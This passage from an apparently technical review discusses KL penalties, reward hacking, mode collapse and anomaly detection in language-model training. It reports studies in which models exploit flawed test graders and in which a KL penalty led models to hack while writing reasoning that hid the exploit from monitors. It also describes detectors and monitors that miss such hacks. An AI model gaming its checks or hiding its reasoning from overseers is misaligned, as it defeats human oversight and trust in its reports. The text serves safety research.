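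With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then wrote nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more empty replies and so more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of that budget toward establishing the same pattern.

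GPT-3.5 compared transcripts in pairs. The table shows how often it chose the transcript from the more heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Most of the teacher's KL divergence from the base model came from its first few replies. Once a conversation contains several empty turns, the base model itself predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds almost no KL. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.08 nats per token, which makes the policy look very close to its reference. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without changing the total budget, the average fell further, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent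 with 20. Developers who watch only the KL per token could therefore see it fall while behavior gets worse.

A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always follow a pattern that the base model produces in only about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student in this way. If they are right, the policy is more than 10 nats from the people the base model imitates, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the base model itself.

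The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can switch a predictor into a simple, inhuman pattern with little divergence from the reference. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the highest-scoring policies are generally simple. The result rests on only six trained policies, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Positive-sounding replies are also a poor measure of teaching, so any policy strongly optimized for them would probably have taught badly.

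### A reference that leaves out doubtful actions

Their proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the reference. It takes the lowest probability from its plausible models of the demonstrator, so if the true model μ is among them, this imitator, ν, never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. It follows that

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ)

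Any policy within a given budget of the cautious imitator is therefore also within that budget of the trusted person. If the person would never alter the tests, any policy that ever alters them has infinite divergence and exceeds any finite budget. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The remedy has several drawbacks. When plausible models disagree, there may be no policy close enough to the imitator, and the agent must then stop or ask for help. The theory guarantees that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum over all steps is finite. The probability at step t could therefore fall as slowly as 1/√t, for example, in which case the agent would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and continue to ask indefinitely.

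The rule also excludes good behavior. If one plausible model of the programmer gives the novel correct patch no probability, the agent can't write that patch without help. Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in it could overlook the same possibility.

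### A penalty that stopped the hacking

In one coding experiment, an ordinary KL penalty kept exploitation out. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems whose grader had a known flaw. They then tested it under four system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The table averages their results over the four prompts.

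| Training | Problems solved | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.05% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated hacking but also removed most of the improvement. The version in the last row trains the model under a non-default system prompt and penalizes it for drifting from its original behavior under the default one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this discourages hacking everywhere, so the model rarely finds the exploit and training has little chance to reinforce it.

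The accuracy gains are only a few percentage points and varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the last two rows is uncertain, but the difference in hacking is far too large to be noise.

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, no KL penalty they tried stopped the hacking. Two differences could explain the different results. Zhao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, five times the strongest in the other experiment. Their reference model also showed no hacking when they tested it, while Damani and colleagues' reference had learned from demonstrations that included cheating.

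Besides limiting a policy's distance from a reference, developers can penalize the size of the gradient that updates it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) do this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in behavior changes the score a lot. They argue that exploits often lie on such peaks, as when a judge accepts wrong answers only if they have a certain format. Their method did better than a KL penalty whether the reward came from a learned reward model, a rule-based check or a language model judge. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete, and it doesn't cover exploits that score well across a broad range of behavior.

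### A penalty that made the hacking harder to see

In June 2026, *Preliminary investigation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found a less welcome effect in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models trained on programming problems, fewer than 2% of which they solved at the start, and earned reward for passing the tests. Their instructions included a description of the environment's known weaknesses and a request not to exploit them.

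The models learned to hack with and without a KL penalty. The penalty mainly affected the reasoning they wrote beforehand. Reasoning is *unfaithful* when it doesn't match what the model then does, for example when the model describes an honest attempt and then uses an exploit. In three pairs of runs with Olmo-3-32b, the penalty consistently made the reasoning less faithful. In a single pair with Qwen-2.5-32b, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

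The likely mechanism is that the penalty applies to every token that is unusual for the original model, including tokens in the reasoning. The original model's reasoning describes honest attempts to solve the problem, so any discussion of an exploit draws a large penalty. If the trained model can carry out the exploit without discussing it, it can avoid that penalty and still get the reward. UK AISI found that the KL divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one that rewarded faithfulness.

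The penalty was also weak compared with the reward. At the study's coefficient of 0.02, an exploit that the reference model would write once in a million attempts incurs a penalty of 0.28, while a successful hack earned a reward of 4. This comparison is rough because the algorithm rescales rewards during training. But the instructions had described the weaknesses, which probably made the exploits more likely under the reference model and so reduced the penalty further.

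Applying the penalty only to the final output roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. A small direct penalty for unfaithfulness nearly eliminated it, though the researchers worry that a model might learn to satisfy the faithfulness judge. Models that hacked openly showed about three times as much misaligned behavior on other tests, so making the reasoning more honest didn't make the models safer overall.

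The researchers call their results preliminary. The exploits were few and easy, and the same ones worked on every problem. The effect also occurs only if the model can carry out an exploit without reasoning about it in writing, which may not be possible for harder exploits. The researchers also don't know whether leading companies use such penalties. Still, the study shows that developers who read a model's reasoning to catch hacking may lose that evidence because of a penalty they added to prevent hacking, and measuring the model's distance from the reference can't show this loss.

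### When the limit holds

A KL limit can keep an exploit rare if the limit is small compared with log(1/p), where p is the exploit's probability under the reference. If the exploit appears in one of every million reference outputs, a limit of 1 nat meaningfully restricts it, but a limit of 10 nats hardly does. The limit has to cover the whole episode, because a policy can diverge from the reference once to enter a bad pattern and then continue it with almost no further divergence.

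If a penalty replaces the fixed budget, it must exceed the reward gained by switching to the exploit, so the reward needs an upper bound or at least light tails. Even then, a penalty strong enough to exclude the exploit also excludes good behavior that is equally rare.

Exploitation must also be truly rare under the reference for closeness to keep it out. If the demonstrations contain cheating, or if the reference is a model that gives some probability to acts its demonstrators would never perform, an optimizer can find those acts and make them more likely. The danger is greatest in new situations, where there is the least evidence for ruling any act out.

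Current systems meet some of these conditions some of the time. The evidence supports using a KL limit as one safeguard against exploits that the reference almost never produces, especially when rewards are bounded. It doesn't support relying on the limit alone, or treating a low KL as a sign that a policy isn't hacking.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Published experiments rarely report how probable the exploit was under the reference. If 1,000 reference outputs contain no hacking, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A policy that always uses an exploit with that rate must diverge from the reference by about 6 nats, compared with about 21 nats for an exploit with a rate of one in a billion. Researchers could narrow this range by computing the probability, under the reference, of the exploits that a trained policy found. This would give a lower bound on the probability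 of the whole class of exploits, since other versions of the same trick add to the total.

Researchers should measure the tails of the error instead of the reward, and should sample outputs from optimized policies as well as from the reference. They can do this on tasks with a reliable hidden check, where they can calculate the error by subtracting the true result from the proxy score.

The most informative experiment would train many policies on the same flawed reward, some with penalties of different strengths and kinds and others with early stopping instead of a penalty. Throughout training, researchers would record total KL, true accuracy and hacking in the final outputs, and they would state which KL estimator they used. They would also plant exploits with different probabilities under the reference. If penalized policies hacked less than unpenalized ones at the same accuracy, with the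 largest difference for the rarest exploits, closeness to the reference would be protecting against exploitation. If both groups hacked equally at the same accuracy, the penalty would only be slowing training, as Gao and colleagues' results suggest it sometimes does.

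## Do human preferences already reward familiarity?

A KL penalty may not be the only part of RLHF that favors typical behavior. If the people who compare responses tend to prefer familiar text, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward typicality as well as quality. Training would then discourage unusual writing through both the penalty and the reward, and dropping the penalty would leave the bias in the reward.

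Researchers have suggested that a human preference for familiar text may cause *mode collapse*, the loss of variety in a model's outputs after training. A collapsed model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time.

### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame mode collapse partly on what they call typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like things they have seen before and more readily believe statements that are easy to process. Their model of the learned reward for a response y to a prompt x is

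r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's true quality, π_ref is the base model, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good responses gets a higher reward.

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), as derived earlier. Substituting this reward adds a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels, leaving

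π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true/β)

An exponent above 1 sharpens the base model's distribution, which Karan and Du did deliberately to improve reasoning.

Suppose a base model tells one coffee joke 60% of the time and an equally funny one 40% of the time. With α = 0, the best policy keeps the 60–40 split at any β. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 2, and the more common joke's share rises to 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. With β = 0.02, the exponent is 11 and the share is 99%.

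The bias would also affect the four patches if people's preferences supplied the reward. The novel correct patch starts 300 times rarer than the ordinary correct one, so it needs a lead in true quality of (α + β) ln(300) to become as common. With α = 0.2, that lead is 2.28 at β = 0.2 and 1.25 at β = 0.02. Without the bias, the required leads would be 1.14 and 0.11. Weakening the penalty therefore cuts the required lead by about 45% with the bias, compared with 90% without it.

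### Estimating the bias

To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Then they fitted a model that uses the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which response people rated more helpful.

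The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

These values can't go straight into the exponent, because the theory uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the estimate uses the average per token. For two responses of L tokens each, the estimate implies an exponent of 1 + α/(Lβ). If the two coffee jokes are each 20 tokens long, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 1.14 instead of 3.85, and the common joke's share rises from 60% to 61% instead of 83%. At β = 0.02, it rises to 73%. So the data support a positive bias, but the sharpening it causes may be modest unless the penalty is weak.

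Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers couldn't match these pairs for correctness. One dataset used GPT-4's judgments and another mixed human and automatic ones, so this is weaker evidence about people.

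### What else raters might be rewarding

Two equally correct responses can differ in quality. Familiar wording and a conventional structure often make an explanation easier to follow, and a rater who prefers the clearer explanation isn't making a mistake. α would then partly measure quality that the correctness rating missed, and typicality would be useful evidence of that quality, as supporters of the third view would expect.

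Length may also matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that preferred responses tend to be longer and that raters favor responses that agree with the user. Later tokens can be easier to predict because more text precedes them, so a longer response may have a higher average log-probability without being more familiar. The paper also argues that correcting one such bias can redirect training toward another, so subtracting typicality from the reward might lead the policy to pad its answers.

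Text that is typical for a base model may not be familiar to a person. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favor text that is especially probable under particular language models. It warns that reward models may learn the styles of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, whose outputs are common in preference data.

A better test would use pairs of responses with the same content, one worded conventionally and the other unusually. One group of people would answer comprehension questions about the responses, and another would say which one in each pair they preferred. If people still preferred the conventional version when both were equally easy to understand, that would be much stronger evidence of a bias toward familiar wording.

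### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy, *Verbalized Sampling*, that requires no training. A user might ask the model for five jokes and the probability of each. The most typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list, whereas a request for one joke favors one particular joke.

The table compares this with asking for one response at a time and with asking for a plain list. The first three rows show differences in meaning on a 0 to 100 scale, averaged across models. The last three show people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how much the outputs in each pair differed.

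| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, computed | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, computed | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, computed | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, rated | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, rated | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, rated | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list accounts for most of the gain on the computed measure. People noticed a larger benefit from the probabilities in poems and stories, but hardly any in jokes.

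Quality held up fairly well. A language model judge scored the poems about the same as those from other prompts. Smaller models wrote somewhat worse with the basic version, while larger ones improved with more elaborate versions. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, 100 responses included 67% of the known answers, up from 10%, and 96% of responses were correct, down from 100%. A plain list covered 64% of the known answers.

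Later tests gave mixed results on whether the probabilities are necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. When GPT-4o gave 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 87% with probabilities and 93% without. *PopGen* (2026), a study of how to generate varied partners for cooperative AI agents, found that asking for a distribution consistently increased variety. Continuing the request over several turns improved quality but reduced variety, because later answers followed the themes of earlier ones.

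The prompting remedy shows that collapsed models can still produce varied answers. It is weak evidence about why they collapsed, since it could work whether the cause was biased raters or something else in training.

### Collapse without human preferences

Models also lose variety when an automatic check supplies the reward, so typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) blame the training objective. They argue that, under common settings, even a policy that optimizes this objective perfectly concentrates on one kind of answer.

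They give two reasons. The first is that a weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward. If two answers are equally probable under the base model, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. The second is that equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions, as the passing patches did.

The second reason explains why training fails to add variety among correct answers, but not why it removes variety that was already there. GX-Chen and colleagues saw such a loss in their own experiment, in which they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favored. The best policy would have kept both answers in their original proportions.

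The learning process may cause mode collapse. An answer that happens to appear more often in a batch gets more reinforcement, so it appears more often in the next batch too. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability that the policy produces it.

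GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Every answer above a quality threshold gets the reward of the most typical good answer, plus a bonus of β times the log of how much rarer it is than that answer. The bonus exactly offsets the differences in the base model's probabilities for these answers, and in many runs the trained model gave 1 and 2 about equally often. In open-ended chat, the method with a forward KL penalty averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for GRPO. Because the method overwrites the rewards of all good answers, it would also remove any typicality bias in those rewards, so its success in chat doesn't show which explanation is right.

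The method works only if the threshold admits only good answers. In the patch example, the exploit passes the tests and is the rarest passing patch, so it would get the largest bonus. At β = 0.2, the best policy would produce the ordinary correct patch, the novel correct patch and the exploit about 33% of the time each. Under the ordinary penalty, the exploit's share was 0.10%.

### Changing the divergence

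Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL in particular. Their method first finds the problems the starting model already solves reliably and stores a correct answer to each. During training, a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty keeps the policy likely to produce the stored answers. The penalty does not apply to the harder problems.

They trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to write database queries, then measured pass@16 on similar problems and on a second database benchmark. The last column shows average coverage on six mathematics tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

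| | Similar problems | Second benchmark | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Forward KL did no better than reverse KL on similar problems, but it preserved much more of the model's other abilities. In a separate test, a model that wrote queries in several styles kept only one after training with reverse KL, but kept several with forward KL.

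This seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that neither direction of KL prevents collapse by itself. But Li and colleagues changed more than the direction, since their policy also rehearses correct answers from the starting model. Testing a reverse KL penalty on the same easy problems would show how much the direction matters. The policy trained without a penalty also lost coverage, so reverse KL can't be the only cause.

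### Variety lost before any reward

Much of the loss of variety can happen during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example responses before it receives any reward. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' own test with the Tulu models, about 70% of the loss came before preference training. The variety of poems fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after fine-tuning, and then to 10.8 after preference training.

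*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three ways of training the open model Olmo 3. The "Think" version, which was fine-tuned to imitate reasoning by two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning during fine-tuning and another 4 points in preference training. The "Instruct" version, which used examples from more sources, lost 38% during fine-tuning and another 23 points in preference training. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its variety on average.

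Some of this loss of variety is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test.

But imitation doesn't always reduce variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the rate at which two of a model's answers match by the rate at which two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started near 1, and a little fine-tuning pushed its ratio as high as 2.2. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, all four models had ratios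 within 10% of 1 on every survey.

On programming problems, where variety was measured by how similar the programs were, two models started out more varied than people and two started out less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in matching rates can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence of the model from the people it imitates. Better imitation therefore brings a model closer to the variety of its examples, which helps only if the examples are varied, and examples from two teachers may not be varied enough.

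### Separating the data from the objective

Each explanation fits some of these results and leaves others unexplained.

| Explanation | Fits | Doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer typical text | Further loss during preference training | Loss during fine-tuning, or with automatic rewards |
| A weak penalty magnifies reward gaps | Collapse onto the highest-scoring answer | Collapse among equally rewarded answers |
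| Learning reinforces whatever it samples | The runs that settled on 1 or 2 | Olmo versions that kept 93% of their variety |
| Too few or too uniform examples | Loss during fine-tuning, and models that are too varied | Further loss during preference training |

None of these studies varied the typicality bias in human preferences while keeping the rest of training the same. Researchers could train one reward model on ordinary human choices and a second on the same choices, reweighted so that preferred and rejected responses match in typicality and length. They would then train copies of one policy against each reward model, with the same algorithm and β, on prompts that have many equally good answers. If the bias causes collapse, the policies trained against the second reward model should keep more variety. If the objective or the learning process causes it, both groups should collapse about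 equally.

A third group could receive a constant reward for every good answer plus α log π_ref, with α set by the researchers. For any two good answers, the theory predicts that training will multiply their log-odds by 1 + α/β. At α = 0 the odds shouldn't change, so any collapse there would have to come from the learning process. Repeated runs would help identify this kind of collapse, because chance reinforcement should sometimes favor an answer that was less likely under the base model, which typicality bias alone would not do.

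## Can unusual good behavior be told from unusual bad behavior?

Restoring variety requires choosing which rare outputs to encourage. GX-Chen and colleagues' bonus for rare answers would encourage an exploit, while a penalty on rarity would suppress a novel correct patch. Researchers have tried to separate rare good outputs from rare bad ones with anomaly detectors, and the best detectors use information other than rarity.

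### When unfamiliar data looks normal

A density-based anomaly score, the negative log-probability under a fitted model, should at least be high for data unlike anything in the model's training set. But in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, received low scores.

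The model gave unseen CIFAR-10 images an average score of 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. A lower score means a higher density, so by this measure the house numbers were more normal than the kind of image the model was trained on. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of model behaved the same way, and stopping training early didn't help.

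Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the average values and spread of the data. The house-number images vary less, so they lie nearer the middle of the range the model learned, like the origin in the earlier Gaussian example.

### Why a perfect density would not settle it

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that density-based detection can flag the wrong points as anomalies even when the density is exactly right, so a better model would not necessarily solve the problem.

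In one example, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are close to black. The near-black pixels are spread over a range of colors 1,000 times as large as the white pixels' range, so the two groups have the same density. A density score treats the white pixels as normal and flags a particular dark gray instead, and so does a test based on the typical set. Most people would call the white pixels the anomalies.

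Density depends on the scale used to record the data. Stretching part of the scale lowers the density there, even though the new numbers carry the same information. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of scale can give every point any density. They also prove that a change can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Their proofs cover continuous data, but they note that text involves similar arbitrary choices, such as which inputs count as the same. For example, suppose programmers write the ordinary correct patch in 1,000 equally common wordings with a total probability of 0.30, so each wording has a probability of 0.0003. If the exploit has only one wording, a model that scores exact text rates it as no rarer than any single wording of the patch.

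### A bonus in one method and a penalty in another

Some methods reward novelty instead of penalizing it. In reinforcement learning, an agent that repeats what already works may never find anything better, so developers sometimes add a bonus for unfamiliar situations. Le Lan and Dinh mention two such methods, whose bonuses serve as a proxy for the information the agent might gain.

The table adds or subtracts a tenth of each patch's anomaly score from its test reward.

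| Patch | Test reward | With novelty bonus | With novelty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and correct | 1 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary and wrong | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Novel and correct | 1 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| Exploit | 1 | 1.81 | 0.19 |

The exploit scores highest under the bonus, while the penalty puts both rare patches, the novel one and the exploit, below the ordinary correct one. The gap between the novel patch and the exploit is 0.12 in both cases.

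Whether to reward or penalize unusual behavior depends on how much harm a bad experiment can do. A strange move in a simulated game can lose at most one game, and the rules determine whether it worked, so a bonus is reasonable. An agent managing a company's files could do permanent damage with one strange command. Exploration bonuses also tend to compare behavior with the agent's own past, so they shrink as the behavior becomes familiar, while a penalty for departing from fixed human data doesn't shrink with repetition.

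### Looking for reward hacking as an anomaly

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether distance from a trusted policy could expose reward hacking. They trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards in traffic and pandemic simulators. Larger policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and the change could be abrupt. In one traffic task, small policies merged their cars onto the highway, but policies above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. Developers who extrapolated from the smaller policies would have had little warning of this change.

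One of the researchers labeled each policy acceptable or problematic by its true reward. A detector then ran each policy and measured, at regular intervals, how far its choice of actions was from the trusted policy's in the same situation. The researchers report the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one, which would be 50% if the detector were guessing.

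No detector worked well on every task. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence reached 88.9% on one traffic task but only 45.2% on the pandemic task. A detector that used the range of distances over the run instead of the average reached 88.1% on the pandemic task but only 57.1% on another traffic task. The range may work better on the pandemic task because a bad policy there departs sharply from the trusted one at a few moments, which an average over 200 days would dilute. Developers would need labeled examples of hacking to know which detector to choose.

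The samples were also small. The pandemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs. The two results therefore mean that one detector ranked 19 pairs correctly and the other ranked 37 correctly.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested detectors on a larger set of 2,156 episodes from games, robot simulations and other tasks. Experts judged 21.3% of the episodes to be hacks. Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, caught 65% of the hacks, and 70% of the episodes it flagged were hacks. A combination of six specialized detectors caught 82%, and 78% of the episodes it flagged were hacks. The component that contributed most compared the proxy reward with the true objective, so the combination did not rely on unusualness alone. Developers often can't make this comparison during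 real training because they lack the true objective.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share of flagged outputs that are actually exploits depends heavily on how common exploits are. Suppose that of every 100 outputs, one is an exploit, four are novel and correct, and 95 are ordinary. These numbers and the detector's flag rates are invented.

| Kind of output | Number per 100 | Share flagged | Flags |
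|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Novel and correct | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| Ordinary | 95 | 2% | 1.9 |

The detector catches nearly every exploit and rarely flags ordinary work, but only about 16% of its flags (0.9 of 5.6) are exploits. Half are novel correct outputs, and developers who discarded everything it flagged would lose 70% of such outputs.

Even if the detector never flagged an ordinary output, only 24% of its flags would be exploits, because the novel correct outputs it flagged would still outnumber them three to one. For half its flags to be exploits, the detector would also have to flag fewer than a quarter of the novel correct outputs, but it can't distinguish them from exploits by rarity alone.

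The same arithmetic applies to Shihab and colleagues' results, which imply that Isolation Forest flagged about 7% of honest episodes. If hacks made up 1% of episodes instead of 21.3%, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 8% of its flags would be correct, down from 70%. For the specialized combination, the share would fall from 78% to about 12%.

A second test can help a lot if it depends on something other than rarity. Suppose developers run such a test on the flagged outputs in the table, and 95% of exploits fail it but only 5% of honest outputs do. If the test's errors are independent of the detector's, about 78% of the flagged outputs that fail it are exploits.

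### An independent check of the result

The most direct such test rechecks the result in a way the policy couldn't influence. For the four patches, developers could run a hidden copy of the tests. Both correct patches would pass, and the ordinary wrong patch and the exploit would fail.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, compares results on visible and held-out tests and has people review the suspicious cases. Few hacks passed all the held-out tests when the problem was unambiguous. But some legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. A failed held-out test is therefore good evidence that a program is wrong, but weaker evidence that the model cheated. This distinction matters much more if developers also penalize dishonesty than if they only withhold the reward for correctness.

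Hidden tests can miss an exploit when they have the same gap as the visible tests. For instance, if both suites use only small inputs, a patch that works only on small inputs will pass both.

Having a language model read the record of an agent's actions may be a poor substitute for checking the result. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a small test in which a model received the task, the agent's actions and the final outcome, and judged whether the agent had cheated. It flagged only 35% of the reward hacks but 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The model could see what the agent had tried, but to tell whether the attempt had affected the score, it would also have needed the grader's code and a record of how the grader reached its result.

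In mathematics, a rare answer can be easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a function uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and a certain determinant of its derivatives is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial function can undo it. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

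A computer can verify a counterexample of this kind by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function cannot be undone. This check is more complete than most software tests. It covers everything the conjecture asserts, so there is no further reason to doubt a counterexample that passes just because it is unusual. The conjecture was notorious for published proofs that turned out to contain errors, so a typicality score fitted to that literature would have favored another false proof.

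### Comparing optimized behavior with ordinary behavior

When no program can check the result, people may still be able to say which of two behaviors is better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to correct a flawed reward. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the current reward.
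2. A person compares the policy's behavior with that of a reference policy and says which is better.
3. A neural network learns a correction, which the method adds to the original reward.
4. The corrected reward becomes the current one.

The correction is designed to change the original reward as little as possible. If the original reward already ranks a pair of behaviors the same way the person does, training pushes the correction toward zero for both. If it doesn't, training lowers the reward of the behavior the person did not prefer and, where possible, leaves the reward of the preferred one unchanged.

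The tests give the exploit and the ordinary correct patch the same reward, but a programmer would prefer the correct patch, so the correction would lower the exploit's reward. The programmer might consider the novel correct patch as good as the ordinary one. The tests also reward these two equally, so the novel patch would keep its full reward. The ordinary patch is a point of comparison, and the policy doesn't have to stay close to it.

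The first step also makes exploits easier to find. If a policy uses an exploit once in 1,000 outputs, 100 random comparisons have only about a 10% chance of including it. Once training has made the exploit common, almost any comparison will include it. Letting the exploit become common is safe in a simulator or a secure test environment, but not where it could do real damage.

The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks described earlier. Within the limits they set on the number of comparisons, it matched or beat every alternative they tried, including penalties for leaving the reference policy. It even worked with a randomly initialized reference policy. In the glucose task, though, performance eventually got worse when they trained on the repaired reward for longer than the method originally had.

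A program generated the preferences in these comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors. Human reviewers can also make systematic mistakes, as the people judging the robotic hand did. A programmer who finds the novel patch hard to follow might reject it, and the correction would teach the policy to avoid good work.

### Changing the reference or the features

Le Lan and Dinh suggest replacing a single density with the ratio of the density for normal data to the density for a background that represents the anomalies. This ratio stays the same however the data is recorded. Suppose a background model fitted to known cheating gives the exploit a probability of 0.9 and the novel patch 0.0001. Dividing the base model's probabilities by these gives about 0.0003 for the exploit and 10 for the novel patch, so the ratio separates the two patches even though both are rare under the base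 model.

But developers have to guess in advance what anomalies look like, and *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) shows how much the guess matters. A ratio-based detector for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.95 when the background was created by altering images in one way. With random alterations, the AUROC was 0.05, which means the detector almost always ranked the images the wrong way round. A ratio fitted to known cheating could likewise miss a new kind of exploit.

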